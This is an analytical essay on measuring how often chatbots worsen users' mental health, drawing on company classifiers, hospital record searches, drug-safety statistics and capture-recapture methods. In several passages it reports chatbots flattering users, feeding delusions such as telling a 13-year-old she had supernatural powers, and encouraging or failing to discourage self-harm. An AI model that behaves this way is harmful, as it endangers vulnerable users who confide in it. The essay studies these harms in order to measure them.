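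Outsiders can test part of a company's detection system by posing as users at risk. For the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers from the American non-profit Common Sense Media explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new teenage accounts linked to a parent account. ChatGPT is supposed to alert parents to dangerous conversations, but the testers received no alerts from these accounts.

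OpenAI replied that alerts can take hours to start working after a parent links an account, so most of the tests may have finished too early. Common Sense Media answered that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. If the testers are right, the alerts have low sensitivity in a teenager's first days of use. This doesn't show that OpenAI's prevalence figures are too low, because a system that contacts parents may need much stronger evidence than one that only counts users. But planting known cases is an easy way to measure sensitivity, and a company could let outsiders test the classifier behind its published rates this way.

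### Who can check the figures

One would expect the most severe dependence among users of companion apps, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures are for general-purpose chatbots. Moore and colleagues cite a report by the company behind Replika, a popular companion app, that the app had more than 40 million users in 2025. That figure could be the denominator for a rate of harm, but the rate also needs a count of harms. Sharma and colleagues describe an outside study of Replika by Zhang and colleagues, who identified six kinds of harmful behaviour by the app in conversations that users had shared on Reddit. People tend to post shocking or funny exchanges, so these conversations have the same limits as other selected logs.

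Regulators can demand records that researchers can only ask for. In December 2025, 42 American state attorneys general wrote to chatbot developers to demand safeguards against delusional and sycophantic replies. Associated Press' *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm* (2026) reports that several states have since subpoenaed OpenAI as part of an investigation into user safety. Such investigations may uncover internal estimates, but they aim to find out whether a company broke the law, and investigators don't have to publish a rate. Lawsuits can reveal one person's conversations in great detail but, like donated logs, those conversations don't show how common such cases are.

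A count of cases that a company's own staff have confirmed would not show how common these harms are either. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it has to review. If the group doubled in size, it might confirm twice as many cases even if the number of people in trouble stayed the same.

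Companies have a serious argument for keeping conversations private. People tell chatbots about abuse, affairs and suicidal thoughts that they have told nobody else about, and removing a name doesn't hide a person whose story is recognisable. Some would stop confiding in a chatbot if they thought a stranger might read what they wrote. In Anthropic's study, automated systems processed the conversations and researchers received summaries instead of the raw text. Anthropic also keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. Moore and colleagues want companies to share more, but they decided not to release their own participants' logs in full.

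The case for independent access is partly practical. Moore and colleagues had to find their participants through channels with limited public reach, and they interpret the companies' own publications as showing that many more users are being harmed. They argue that companies should not treat data on psychological safety as proprietary, and should use secure repositories to give independent researchers and public health authorities anonymised data on people who came to harm. They want the data to include borderline cases, which might reveal early warning signs, and they want companies to publish the results of safety studies, whatever they are. Companies also have a conflict of interest, since they would benefit from a low number and they choose the definition, the cutoff and what to publish.

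Privacy is a good reason not to hand over millions of conversations, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI left out its classifier's precision, a single number that identifies nobody. Privacy doesn't rule out counting users either, since OpenAI has already published rates per user. An independent check would require some intrusion. Outside clinicians could read a few hundred flagged conversations and a few hundred that were nearly flagged, using the company's own computers and taking away only the totals. Asking users' permission first would be kinder, but those who agreed might not be typical.

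Companies could make their figures easier to compare without showing outsiders any conversations. Sharma and colleagues have published the full instructions for their classifier, and Moore and colleagues have released theirs. OpenAI or a companion app could run either one on its own users' conversations and publish the results per user and the share of flags that were correct.

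## Clinical records, case reports and the cases they miss

Unlike chat logs, medical records include a diagnosis, a history and what happened to the patient next. But they cover only people who sought care, and they often omit the patient's chatbot use.

### From an episode to an entry in a study

Suppose that chatbots have worsened the psychosis of 1,000 people in a region. Researchers who search the local psychiatric records will count a person only if the case gets through every one of these steps. The percentages are made up, and each is a share of the people who got through the step before:

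| Step | Share who get through | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The person seeks psychiatric care | 60% | 600 |
| The patient or a relative mentions the chatbot, or a clinician asks | 30% | 180 |
| The clinician writes it down | 50% | 90 |
| The keyword search finds the note | 90% | 81 |
| The raters agree that it is a case | 80% | 65 |

The study finds 65 of the 1,000 cases, or about one in 15, even though only one step loses more than half of the people who reach it. If two of the percentages were half as large, the study would find about 16.

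If researchers knew these percentages, they could divide the 65 by 0.065 to get back to 1,000. The Curitiba researchers used this approach, called the multiplier method, with drug treatment records. In *Leveraging Relational Evidence*, Flynn and Gustafson (2025) extend it to chains of several steps and warn that the answer is sensitive to errors in the proportions.

Nobody has measured the percentages for chatbot delusions, but the second is probably low. McBain, Cantor and colleagues surveyed 1,009 Americans aged 12 to 21 for *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents* (2026). Of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice, 63% had told nobody, and only 16% had told a trusted adult such as a parent, teacher or physician. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* describes 42 psychology students who had used chatbots for their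 mental health and had also been in psychological treatment. Thirty-five had not told their therapist about the chatbot. However, half of the students were no longer in treatment, and some of those may have finished before they started using a chatbot.

Both studies are about ordinary chatbot use, and people with delusions may be more or less open about theirs. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, notes that some patients admit to using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it, which is what a psychiatrist most needs to know.

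Published case reports show how easily clinical notes can omit a patient's chatbot use. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl who arrived at a London emergency department with insomnia, confusion and delusions of grandeur. Her parents had confiscated her phone and found thousands of messages with a chatbot, which had suggested that she had supernatural powers. She also had a fever, so even with the messages it was unclear how much the chatbot had contributed. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old whose psychosis had barely improved after six weeks of medication. His parents then reported that he was spending most evenings alone with an AI.

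In both cases the information came from parents, so an adult who lives alone would be easier to miss. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* recommends that clinicians ask patients which models they use, how often, what for, and how this use affects their work and relationships.

Case reports can establish that something happens, and they give far more detail than a database. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no history of psychosis or mania who became delusional while using a chatbot, so she may belong to the rare "catalyst" group. The number of such reports is a very poor guide to prevalence. Journals publish cases because they are new, so the reports could stop appearing just as the problem became common.

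### Twenty-eight patients at Vanderbilt

The Vanderbilt figure of 0.013% comes from *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* by Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026). According to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026), the medical center's clinicians examined the records after seeing more patients with AI-related delusions. A hospital that examines its records because its clinicians have noticed cases will tend to find more of them than a hospital chosen at random.

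Bergson and colleagues searched for AI-related words in notes written between December 2022 and April 2026. The records covered 215,712 patients who had received mental health care. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 people into three groups:

| Group | Patients | In a first psychotic episode | Median age |
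|---|---|---|---|
| AI psychosis: chatbot use worsened the psychosis | 28 | 17 (61%) | 27.5 |
| Neutral: used a chatbot for something harmless, such as finding recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) | 29 |
| AI-related content: delusions about AI, but no recorded chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) | 36.5 |

The raters agreed on 86% of these classifications, and a third person settled the rest. They also assigned each of the 28 AI psychosis cases a role from Torous's typology. Besides the 18 amplified and three catalysed cases already mentioned, there were six in which the chatbot was the object of the delusion and one that fitted none of the roles.

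The comparison groups suggest how much chatbot use the notes leave out. Only 45 patients with psychosis had any recorded use, harmful or neutral. If 5% of the 215,712 patients had a psychotic disorder and a third of those had used a chatbot, there were about 3,600 users, and the notes record chatbot use for about one in 80 of them. Clinicians are surely more likely to write down a harmful conversation than a harmless one, so they will have missed a smaller share of the harm, but nobody knows how much smaller. Some of the 28 people with delusions about AI may also have been using a chatbot without a clinician asking about it. If all of them were, and it had made them worse, the number of cases would double.

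The excess of first episodes is the study's most interesting finding. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people whose psychosis is just starting are "hungry for answers" about their experience. That is plausible, but clinicians' note-taking could produce the same pattern. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, clinicians want to know what has changed in the person's life, and a chatbot is an obvious candidate. They have less reason to look for a new cause when someone with a 20-year history of schizophrenia relapses. Notes about neutral chatbot use, such as asking for recipes, are also more likely to come from a long course of treatment than from a first emergency visit, so the neutral group may contain unusually few first episodes.

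A person having a first psychotic episode may already have had other psychiatric problems. Twenty-five of the 28 had taken psychiatric medication before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital.

Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattery, in May 2024. The months after the release made up about 57% of the search period, so an even spread would have put about 16 cases there. Wider chatbot use and greater awareness of AI psychosis among clinicians could also have contributed to the increase. Bergson and colleagues accept that they cannot show from their design that the model was responsible.

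They describe the 0.013% as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but only the numerator is limited to patients with that diagnosis. The denominator is everyone who received mental health care, including people treated for anxiety or insomnia. If 5% of them had a psychotic disorder, the rate among patients with psychosis would be 0.26%, 20 times as high.

Bergson and colleagues also write that their figure "converges with" OpenAI's 0.07% of weekly users. It's hard to see how, since one figure is more than five times the other and they measure different things.

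The multiplier method shows how far the 0.013% could move. These patients had all reached care, so the first step in the chain drops out. With the last two steps set at 90% and 80% as before, the result depends on the two in the middle:

| Chatbot comes up | Clinician writes it down | Implied cases | Share of mental health patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 81 | 0.04% |
| 30% | 50% | 259 | 0.12% |
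| 10% | 30% | 1,296 | 0.60% |

The range is sixteenfold, and none of it is due to sampling error. The table also assumes that all 28 were real cases of chatbot harm. If some of those patients would have deteriorated just as much without the chatbot, every row should be lower.

### Thirty-eight patients in Denmark

*AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes in detail a similar search by Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard in the Central Denmark Region. They had more than ten million notes on nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, from September 2022 to June 2025. They searched the notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 likely misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested.

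The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes independently, discussed their disagreements, and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Eleven of these cases involved delusions, six involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders, such as using a chatbot to fixate on counting calories. The rest included mania and compulsive checking.

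Thirty-eight out of 54,000 is 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis and mania only by coincidence. The 11 patients with delusions make up 0.02%, close to Vanderbilt's 0.013%. This agreement offers limited reassurance because both teams depended on clinicians who had no routine reason to ask about chatbots.

Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the psychiatrist who led the study, says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg", because the researchers could find only what staff had written down. He also thinks that greater awareness among staff explains part of the rise in such notes.

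He is almost certainly right that the notes miss most chatbot use. They mention a chatbot for 0.2% of patients. McBain and colleagues surveyed young Americans and found that 28% of those who had recently talked to a physician about their mental health had asked a chatbot for advice about it. Young Americans in late 2025 aren't a good match for Danish patients of all ages over the preceding three years, but that can hardly explain a gap of more than a hundredfold.

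The chatbot use missing from the notes may not be mostly harmful. The 38 patients are 30% of those whose notes mentioned a chatbot, while 32 patients had used one constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms, and 20 had used one for practical tasks. If staff are more likely to record a harmful conversation than a helpful one, the share of users who come to harm will look too high in the notes, even though the notes include too few harmed patients.

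Missing notes can't fully explain why Torous never saw the surge of patients he expected. People made psychotic by a chatbot still seek treatment for psychosis, even if nobody asks about the chatbot, so many new cases would mean more patients. But if chatbots mostly worsen psychosis in people who would have become patients anyway, as the Vanderbilt cases suggest, the number of patients could stay about the same.

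### What drug side effects teach

Medicine has decades of experience with data that depend on somebody noticing a harm, suspecting a cause and reporting it. Most countries keep a register where doctors, and often patients, can report suspected side effects of drugs. Researchers can measure how many cases a register misses by looking for side effects themselves in a hospital or general practice, then checking which ones are in the register.

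Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies of this kind from 12 countries. *Optimizing classification of diseases through language model analysis of symptoms* summarises their results: the median share of side effects that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Correcting for 94% under-reporting means multiplying the count by about 17, but the multiplier is under 6 at 82% and 50 at 98%. Under-reporting is nearly universal, but its extent varies too much to provide a standard correction for chatbots.

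Even severe reactions can go unreported. Toxic epidermal necrolysis is a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel off, and it is often fatal. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study that found only 4% of 674 episodes had reached the national register. At one Australian hospital, by contrast, staff had reported 72% of 81 severe skin reactions.

Doctors also find it harder to suspect a drug when the harm is a common illness. The painkiller rofecoxib raised the risk of heart attacks, but many patients taking it were already at risk of one. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* found that a network of health record and insurance databases could have revealed the link in 2000 or 2001, about four years before it showed up in voluntary reports. Researchers could use the databases to compare heart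 attack rates even if no doctor had suspected the drug. Suicide among depressed people who use chatbots poses the same difficulty. A psychiatrist will consider the chatbot's role when a patient is in love with it, but may not when a patient with long-standing depression attempts suicide.

Publicity increases the number of reports. After patients in New Zealand switched to a generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine, the national register received an average of six reports of side effects a month. *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding* found that this rose to about 26 a month after newspaper stories and to 79 a month during four months of television coverage. Some of the extra reports may have described symptoms that people already had but had not thought to report. Others may have described nocebo effects, in which people feel worse because they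 expect to.

Official warnings can also increase the number of reports. *Adverse Drug Reactions, Power, Harm Reduction, Regulation and the ADRe Profiles* notes that French reports of rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle, more than doubled after warnings in 2001, and suggests that such rises may reflect what clinicians have learned rather than more harm. Pharmacologists call this notoriety bias. *Real-world pharmacovigilance analysis of adverse events* adds that people may report striking events such as suicidality more readily than less noticeable ones, and that the American register has no reliable count of how many people took each drug. A register can therefore miss most cases of a harm and still show an alarming rise when the harm has not become more common.

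### Incident databases, lawsuits and support groups

Collections of chatbot harms have the same two problems, and usually no doctor has checked the diagnosis. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both compile news reports. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, warns that such databases miss whatever the media miss and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. OpenAI has more incidents in the study than any company except Alphabet, but it also has an enormous number of users and gets a great deal of press attention.

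The number of reports is the product of three things:

reports = people exposed × rate of harm × share of harms reported

In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) try to separate changes in the risk to each user from changes in chatbot use and in reporting. One of their test questions was how often chatbots had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, in conversations with Americans who sought support. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025. If twice as many people had sought such support from chatbots, and each case had become three times as likely to be reported in a newspaper, entries would have risen sixfold with no change in the risk to each user.

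Six of the 12 entries were about individuals, three were about safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies, and three were composite accounts of many people. Mengesha and colleagues estimated that the entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Nearly all of these must come from the composites, one of which draws on OpenAI's statement about its users. The estimate therefore rests partly on OpenAI's telemetry and includes any false positives from its classifier, so it may not be the firm lower limit on the true harm that Mengesha and colleagues take database counts to be.

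OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* records the whole Danish study, with its 38 patients, as a single incident. Its AI-generated explanation states that chatbot use directly led to harm, although the Danish researchers stressed that they had not shown cause and effect.

Lawsuits are even more selective, because a family has to find the conversations, blame the chatbot and persuade a lawyer that the case is worth bringing. This favours deaths, young victims and rich defendants. Support groups such as the Human Line Project hear only from people who know they exist. Østergaard has received many messages about chatbots since 2023, especially from users' relatives, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He published an early warning about chatbots and delusions that year, so people had a reason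 to write to him rather than to another psychiatrist.

Laws that require companies to report incidents will not fill the gap soon. Mengesha and colleagues explain that the European Union's AI Act requires reports of some serious incidents, but authorities have no duty to pool or publish them. California's law covers only a few leading developers and narrow categories of harm, such as harm on a catastrophic scale, so an individual's psychosis would not count.

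### Two lists and the people on neither

Capture-recapture uses the overlap between incomplete lists of people to estimate how many people are on none of them. The idea came from counting fish, where researchers mark and release one catch, then check how many fish in the next catch have marks.

Suppose that a hospital has recorded 60 cases of chatbot-related psychosis in a city and a support group has recorded 40, with 12 people on both lists. The hospital has therefore recorded 12 of the group's 40 cases, or 30%. If it has also recorded 30% of all cases in the city, then its 60 patients are 30% of the total, which must be 200. In general, if n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two lists and m is the number of people on both:

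N = n₁n₂ ÷ m

Here that is 60 × 40 ÷ 12 = 200. The two lists contain 88 different people, so an estimated 112 cases are on neither. The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only 12 shared cases, and its 95% interval is very roughly 120 to 265.

*Drug-Induced Acute Kidney Injury*, which applied the method to a French hospital's records and the national register of side effects, states the conditions the method requires. Everyone on the lists must be a real case under the same definition. The lists must cover the same place and period, and nobody can enter or leave the population during that period. The researchers must recognise everyone who appears on both lists. If they spotted only six of the 12 shared cases above, perhaps because the support group had removed names, the estimate would double to 400.

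The hardest condition to meet is that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a person neither more nor less likely to be on the other. Here is what happens to the same two lists when it fails, with a true total of 200:

| How people get onto the lists | On both lists | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 12 | 200 |
| The support group sends members to the hospital | 24 | 100 |
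| People who distrust hospitals join the group instead | 4 | 600 |
| Nobody can be on both lists | 0 | No answer |

The last row would apply if one list contained only deaths and the other only survivors.

Lists can fail this test even when the organisations have no contact, because some cases are easier to notice than others. Suppose that 100 people have dramatic episodes and 900 have quiet ones, and that each list includes half of the dramatic cases and 2% of the quiet ones. Each list then has 68 people, and about 25 people are on both. The formula gives about 180 cases instead of 1,000, so it misses most of the quiet ones.

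### How many people are enslaved in Britain

The best-known recent dispute about the method concerns modern slavery. In 2014 the British government published an estimate of 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims for the previous year, based on lists that contained 2,744 different people. Binette and Steorts (2021), in *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation*, reproduce the overlaps. Applying the two-list formula to different pairs gives wildly different totals:

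| Pair of lists | People on each | On both | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local authorities and charities | 94 and 567 | 18 | 3,000 |
| Charities and police | 567 and 1,169 | 68 | 9,700 |
| Police and other government bodies | 1,169 and 807 | 81 | 11,600 |
| Charities and the general public | 567 and 336 | 1 | 190,500 |
| Local authorities and the general public | 94 and 336 | 0 | No answer |

Local authorities and charities may have referred people to each other, which would make the first estimate too low. The estimate of 190,500 depends on a single match, and one more would halve it.

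The statistician Bernard Silverman produced the official estimate by using all the lists together, rather than any one pair, in a model that allows for links between some of them. But when Silverman (2019) reanalysed the data in *Multiple Systems Analysis for the quantification of Modern Slavery*, he found that a small proportion of the possible models gave rather different answers, and that other ways of choosing a model might select one of those.

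Adding more lists does not remove the basic difficulty. Binette and Steorts show that researchers always have to assume some relationship between the people on the lists and the people on none, and that they can't use the data to check whether that assumption is right. In *Recapture or Precapture?*, Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014) studied estimates of problem drug use and showed that the standard models can also be seriously biased when one service refers people directly to another. They call these people "precaptured" because the referral put them on the second list.

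### Could it work for chatbot harms?

Nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate of chatbot harms, and the existing lists are poorly suited to producing one. Vanderbilt and the Danish region treat different populations, so their patients hardly overlap. The two incident databases both draw on the news, so both will include a famous case and miss an unreported one, and the formula would at best estimate the number of newsworthy cases. A single family might contact a support group, talk to a journalist the group recommends and then sue, which would put one person on three lists.

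The closest precedent may be research on migrant deaths at sea. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) estimates the number of unreported incidents from which reporting systems recorded each known incident, and allows the number of deaths to vary by incident. This would suit AI incident databases, where one entry may describe a single teenager and another a whole clinic, but it would still need reporting systems that don't all draw on the same newspapers.

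Psychiatric services could estimate cases more dependably by measuring how many their notes miss. Clinicians could interview a random sample of 300 patients with psychosis about their chatbot use and read the chat logs of those who agree. Suppose they found that a chatbot had worsened the symptoms of 30 patients, but the notes written before the interviews mentioned this for only six. The notes would then include about 20% of cases, so the service could multiply its count by five. With only 30 cases, the right multiplier could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 10, but that is a narrower range than anyone can defend today.

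## How to check the estimates against each other

Some of the published figures on chatbots and delusions match almost exactly, but they describe different groups of people, so the match doesn't necessarily mean that the estimates confirm each other. The Danish researchers found signs of harm from chatbots in the notes of 0.07% of psychiatric patients, and OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of its weekly users. About one in 7,700 mental health patients at Vanderbilt had AI psychosis, as did about one in 8,100 people close to the blog's readers in the Astral Codex Ten survey.

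The Danish and OpenAI figures of 0.07% refer to different harms. Counting only delusions, so that both refer to the same harm, lowers the Danish figure to 0.02%. The Danish search also covers 33 months, while OpenAI's figure covers one week.

The matching estimates near 1 in 8,000 point to a disagreement, because AI psychosis, like psychosis in general, should be far more common among psychiatric patients than among a blog's readers and their friends. The blog's rate can be tested in the Central Denmark Region, which, unlike Vanderbilt, serves a fixed population of about 1.4 million people. At 1 in 8,000, about 175 of them would have shown signs of AI psychosis by mid-2025. If all 175 had entered psychiatric care, they would be 0.32% of the region's patients, or 16 times the 0.02% found in the notes. Perhaps the notes miss nearly all cases, most of these people never reached care, or the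 blog's rate is too high for Denmark.

### The delusion figures side by side

The last column of this table judges each figure as an estimate of how many people in that population had delusions that a chatbot caused or worsened:

| Source | Estimate | Population | Period | What counts | Who reports | Likely error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK survey in Bodner and colleagues | 11% | Adults who use AI for mental health | Unclear | AI triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis | The person | Far too high |
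| OpenAI | 0.07% | ChatGPT's weekly users | One week | Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | A classifier | Probably too high, as it includes unrelated illness |
| Danish notes (Aarhus University) | 0.02% | Psychiatric patients | September 2022 to June 2025 | Delusions to which a chatbot may have contributed | Clinicians | Too low |
| Vanderbilt notes (Psychiatric News) | 0.013% | Mental health patients | December 2022 to April 2026 | Psychosis linked to chatbot use | Clinicians | Too low |
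| Astral Codex Ten, loose | 0.012% | People close to the blog's readers | Ever, up to August 2025 | Signs of AI psychosis | Friends and relatives | Unclear |
| Astral Codex Ten, strict | 0.001% | The same | The same | Fully psychotic, with no known risk factors | Friends and relatives | Unclear |

Anthropic's 0.076% is missing because it is a share of conversations, and nobody outside the company can convert it into a share of people.

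Arithmetic can correct for some of the differences between the other figures. For example, the two hospital searches used different keywords. According to the preprint *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, "ChatGPT" was the matching keyword for 53.6% of Vanderbilt's cases, or 15 of the 28. The Danish team searched only for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and their misspellings. If none of the other 13 notes contained the word "chatbot", a search with the Danish keywords would have missed nearly half of Vanderbilt's cases. Correcting for that would raise the Danish figure to at most 0.04%.

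A share of patients is harder to convert into a share of patients who use chatbots. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* cites estimates that roughly 25% to 50% of people in other samples use chatbots for their mental health, but notes that few such estimates exist for clinical populations. If that range held for Vanderbilt's patients, the 0.013% of patients would be 0.026% to 0.052% of those who use chatbots for their mental health.

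### From a week to a year

OpenAI's weekly figure sets limits on the yearly one. If the same people showed signs every week, the yearly share would also be 0.07%. If different people did so each week, it would be 52 times as high, or about 3.6%. For a steady group of users:

yearly share = weekly share × 52 ÷ average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs

| Weeks with signs, per affected person | Yearly share |
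|---|---|
| 52 | 0.07% |
| 26 | 0.14% |
| 12 | 0.30% |
| 4 | 0.91% |
| 1 | 3.64% |

Psychotic episodes often last for weeks or months, which supports the middle rows of the table. But someone who is ill for three months may write about it to ChatGPT in only two of those weeks.

False flags make the yearly figure less trustworthy than the weekly one. Suppose half of the 0.07% of users flagged in a week are real cases who show signs for ten weeks, and half are random errors that fall on different people every week. Over a year, the real cases would add up to 0.18% of users and the errors to 1.82%. Precision would fall from 50% to 9%, even though the classifier had not changed. OpenAI could measure the yearly share by counting the separate accounts it flags in a year, but it would need to check precision again over the full year.

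### Illness that would exist without chatbots

A company that looks for psychosis among hundreds of millions of people will find some even if its product causes none. Brown, Liubertiene and colleagues report in *Psychotic Disorder* that 0.4% of adults in private households in England had a psychotic disorder in the year before the 2023/4 national survey. Pooling the 2007, 2014 and 2023/4 surveys gives 0.5%, with an interval of 0.4% to 0.7%.

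*Prevalence of psychotic disorders and its association with methodological issues* (Moreno-Küstner, Martín and Pastor, 2018) reviewed 73 studies from around the world and found similar rates, with medians of 3.89 per 1,000 people at a given moment and 4.03 per 1,000 over 12 months. (Brown and colleagues quote the second figure as 4.30, apparently because two digits were swapped.) Individual 12-month estimates ranged fifteenfold, from 1.3 to 19.7 per 1,000, even though these illnesses have agreed definitions and standard interviews.

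If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had psychotic disorders at the median rate, about 3.1 million of them would have one at any moment. OpenAI's 0.07% comes to about 560,000 people, less than a fifth as many, even though it also includes people with mania. So OpenAI's figure could be true even if chatbots had made nobody ill.

The 0.07% figure is also compatible with a lot of harm, because many people with a psychotic disorder have few symptoms or never mention them to ChatGPT. If 15% of them showed signs in a given week, they would account for 0.06% of users, or nearly all of the 0.07%. If only 5% did, they would account for 0.02%, and the other 0.05% would need another explanation.

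ChatGPT's users may also be healthier than the general population. Brown and colleagues found a past-year psychotic disorder in 0.1% of working-age adults with jobs and 2.6% of those outside the labour market. *Estimated prevalence of severe mental illness in England*, which draws on about 150,000 cases in health records, reports that severe mental illness was least common at ages 14 to 24. The expected rate among ChatGPT's users could therefore be several times lower than 0.39%.

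Mania raises the expected number again. As an illustration, if 1% of users had bipolar disorder and were manic in 5% of weeks, 0.05% of users would be manic in any given week. *Lifetime and point prevalence of psychotic symptoms in adults with bipolar disorders* (Aminoff, Onyeka and colleagues, 2022) describes delusions and hallucinations as common in bipolar disorder, so adding the rates for mania and psychosis would count some people twice.

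Background rates are also a good test of the UK survey. Its 11% equals 4% of all the adults in its sample, eight times the share of English adults who had any psychotic disorder in the past year. Most respondents who said "yes" must have meant something milder.

The number of new psychosis cases gives an upper limit on how often chatbots make healthy people psychotic. Pooled research puts new psychotic disorders at about 27 per 100,000 people a year. If Scott Alexander's strict estimate of 1 in 100,000 is right, chatbots would add about 4% to that. A clinic that usually sees 100 first episodes a year would see 104, and its staff wouldn't notice the increase, because the number can easily vary by 20 by chance.

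If chatbots instead made 0.07% of their users newly psychotic every year, and half of adults use chatbots, there would be another 35 cases per 100,000 adults each year, more than doubling the number of first episodes. That is hard to reconcile with the account of psychiatrist John Torous, who told Harvard University that he had not seen a wave of such patients. One psychiatrist's experience is fairly strong evidence against a doubling, though it is weak evidence about small changes.

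### Isolating the chatbot's part

A rise in psychosis since 2022 would not by itself show that chatbots were responsible. HealthDay's *Millennials, Gen Z Suffering Increased Rates of Psychosis, Schizophrenia* describes a study of more than 12 million people born in Ontario, Canada, in which new cases rose by 60% among those aged 14 to 20. The increase began with people born in the 1980s, many of whom were past the usual age of onset before ChatGPT existed. Ontario also expanded its services for early psychosis, but *Psychosis Soars in Younger Generations* reports that the researchers argue better detection can't explain the whole rise.

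Researchers would therefore need a time series that starts years before 2022, so that they could project the earlier trend forward and look for a departure from it. Any departure caused by chatbots should be largest in the groups that took them up fastest. Researchers would also have to allow for the pandemic, which makes 2020 and 2021 a poor baseline, and they would need far more cases than a household survey supplies. NatCen, which conducts the English survey, describes the prevalence of psychotic disorder as stable, but the 2023/4 figure is based on 16 confirmed cases, and its interval of 0.2% to 0.7% is consistent with a large change in either direction.

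Futurism's *Psychosis Epidemic* reports that Anthropic's researchers found more conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm in late 2025 than in late 2024, and concludes that the problem is growing. But a change in what people use Claude for could also explain the rise.

An experiment would be much more convincing. When a company replaces its default model, it could give the new one to a random half of users a few weeks early. Both halves would have the same background rate of illness, so any difference in later signs of psychosis would come from the model. Detecting a fall from 0.07% to 0.06% in the share of users with these signs would take about a million users in each half, a small fraction of ChatGPT's users. OpenAI estimated that its 2025 update reduced undesirable replies in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it published only one figure for the share of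 users with signs of psychosis or mania, so outsiders can't tell whether that share fell. The experiment would compare one model with another, so it wouldn't show how users would have fared without any chatbot.

That requires a comparison with people who don't use chatbots, or who use them without becoming ill. Vanderbilt's comparison groups can't be used for this because everyone in them had psychosis. A case-control study could compare the recent chatbot use of people in a first psychotic episode with that of well people of the same age and background.

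The order of events also matters. If someone wrote about being followed in their first conversation with a chatbot, the chatbot did not start that belief. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* describes users who drift towards delusions over days or weeks, a pattern that a single flagged message would not reveal. According to UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, researchers there and at Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records. In at least some cases, this should show whether the symptoms or the heavy use came first.

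### Emotional dependence

The figures on dependence vary even more than those on delusions:

| Source | Figure | Share of whom | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.15% | ChatGPT's weekly users | Possible heightened emotional attachment |
| Pew Research Center | 4% | US adults | Use of chatbots for companionship |
| UK AI Security Institute | 5% | UK survey respondents, past year | Use of bots designed as friends or partners |
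| Buck and Maheux | 35% | US users aged 18 to 25 | Consider an AI system a friend |
| US poll, May 2026 | 39% | US language model users | Growing overly dependent on models for answers |

OpenAI's definition is the closest to serious dependence. It includes signs such as an exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Pew's 4% of adults who seek companionship from chatbots is about 8% of chatbot users. If OpenAI's rate held for Americans, and all the attached users were in this group, about one in 50 of the group would show signs in a given week. The two figures can therefore both be right, but this is a weak test because most companionship users could be happy, or the classifier could miss most of the attached ones.

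Other comparisons are not possible. The 39% is about relying on models for answers, so it can't be used to check a figure on attachment. Bodner and colleagues describe an Anthropic study in which 2.9% of conversations with Claude were emotional, but a few frequent users could account for many of those. Nobody can compare attachment to ChatGPT with attachment to companion apps, because the apps' makers have not published a rate that uses OpenAI's definition.

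OpenAI and MIT came closest to combining the two kinds of evidence. In 2024 they collected 4,076 survey responses from ChatGPT users and built classifiers for signs such as loneliness and possible dependence. But they deliberately recruited many heavy users, who gave 2,333 of the responses, so the results can't show how common these signs are among all users.

Dependence on chatbots has no background rate, because nobody could depend on one before they existed. Loneliness and isolation are older than chatbots, so the useful comparison is between people who use companion chatbots and equally lonely people who don't. Researchers could follow both groups for a year and record how often they see friends. They could also ask a random half of the companion users to cut down, and see whether those people spend more time with others or just feel worse.

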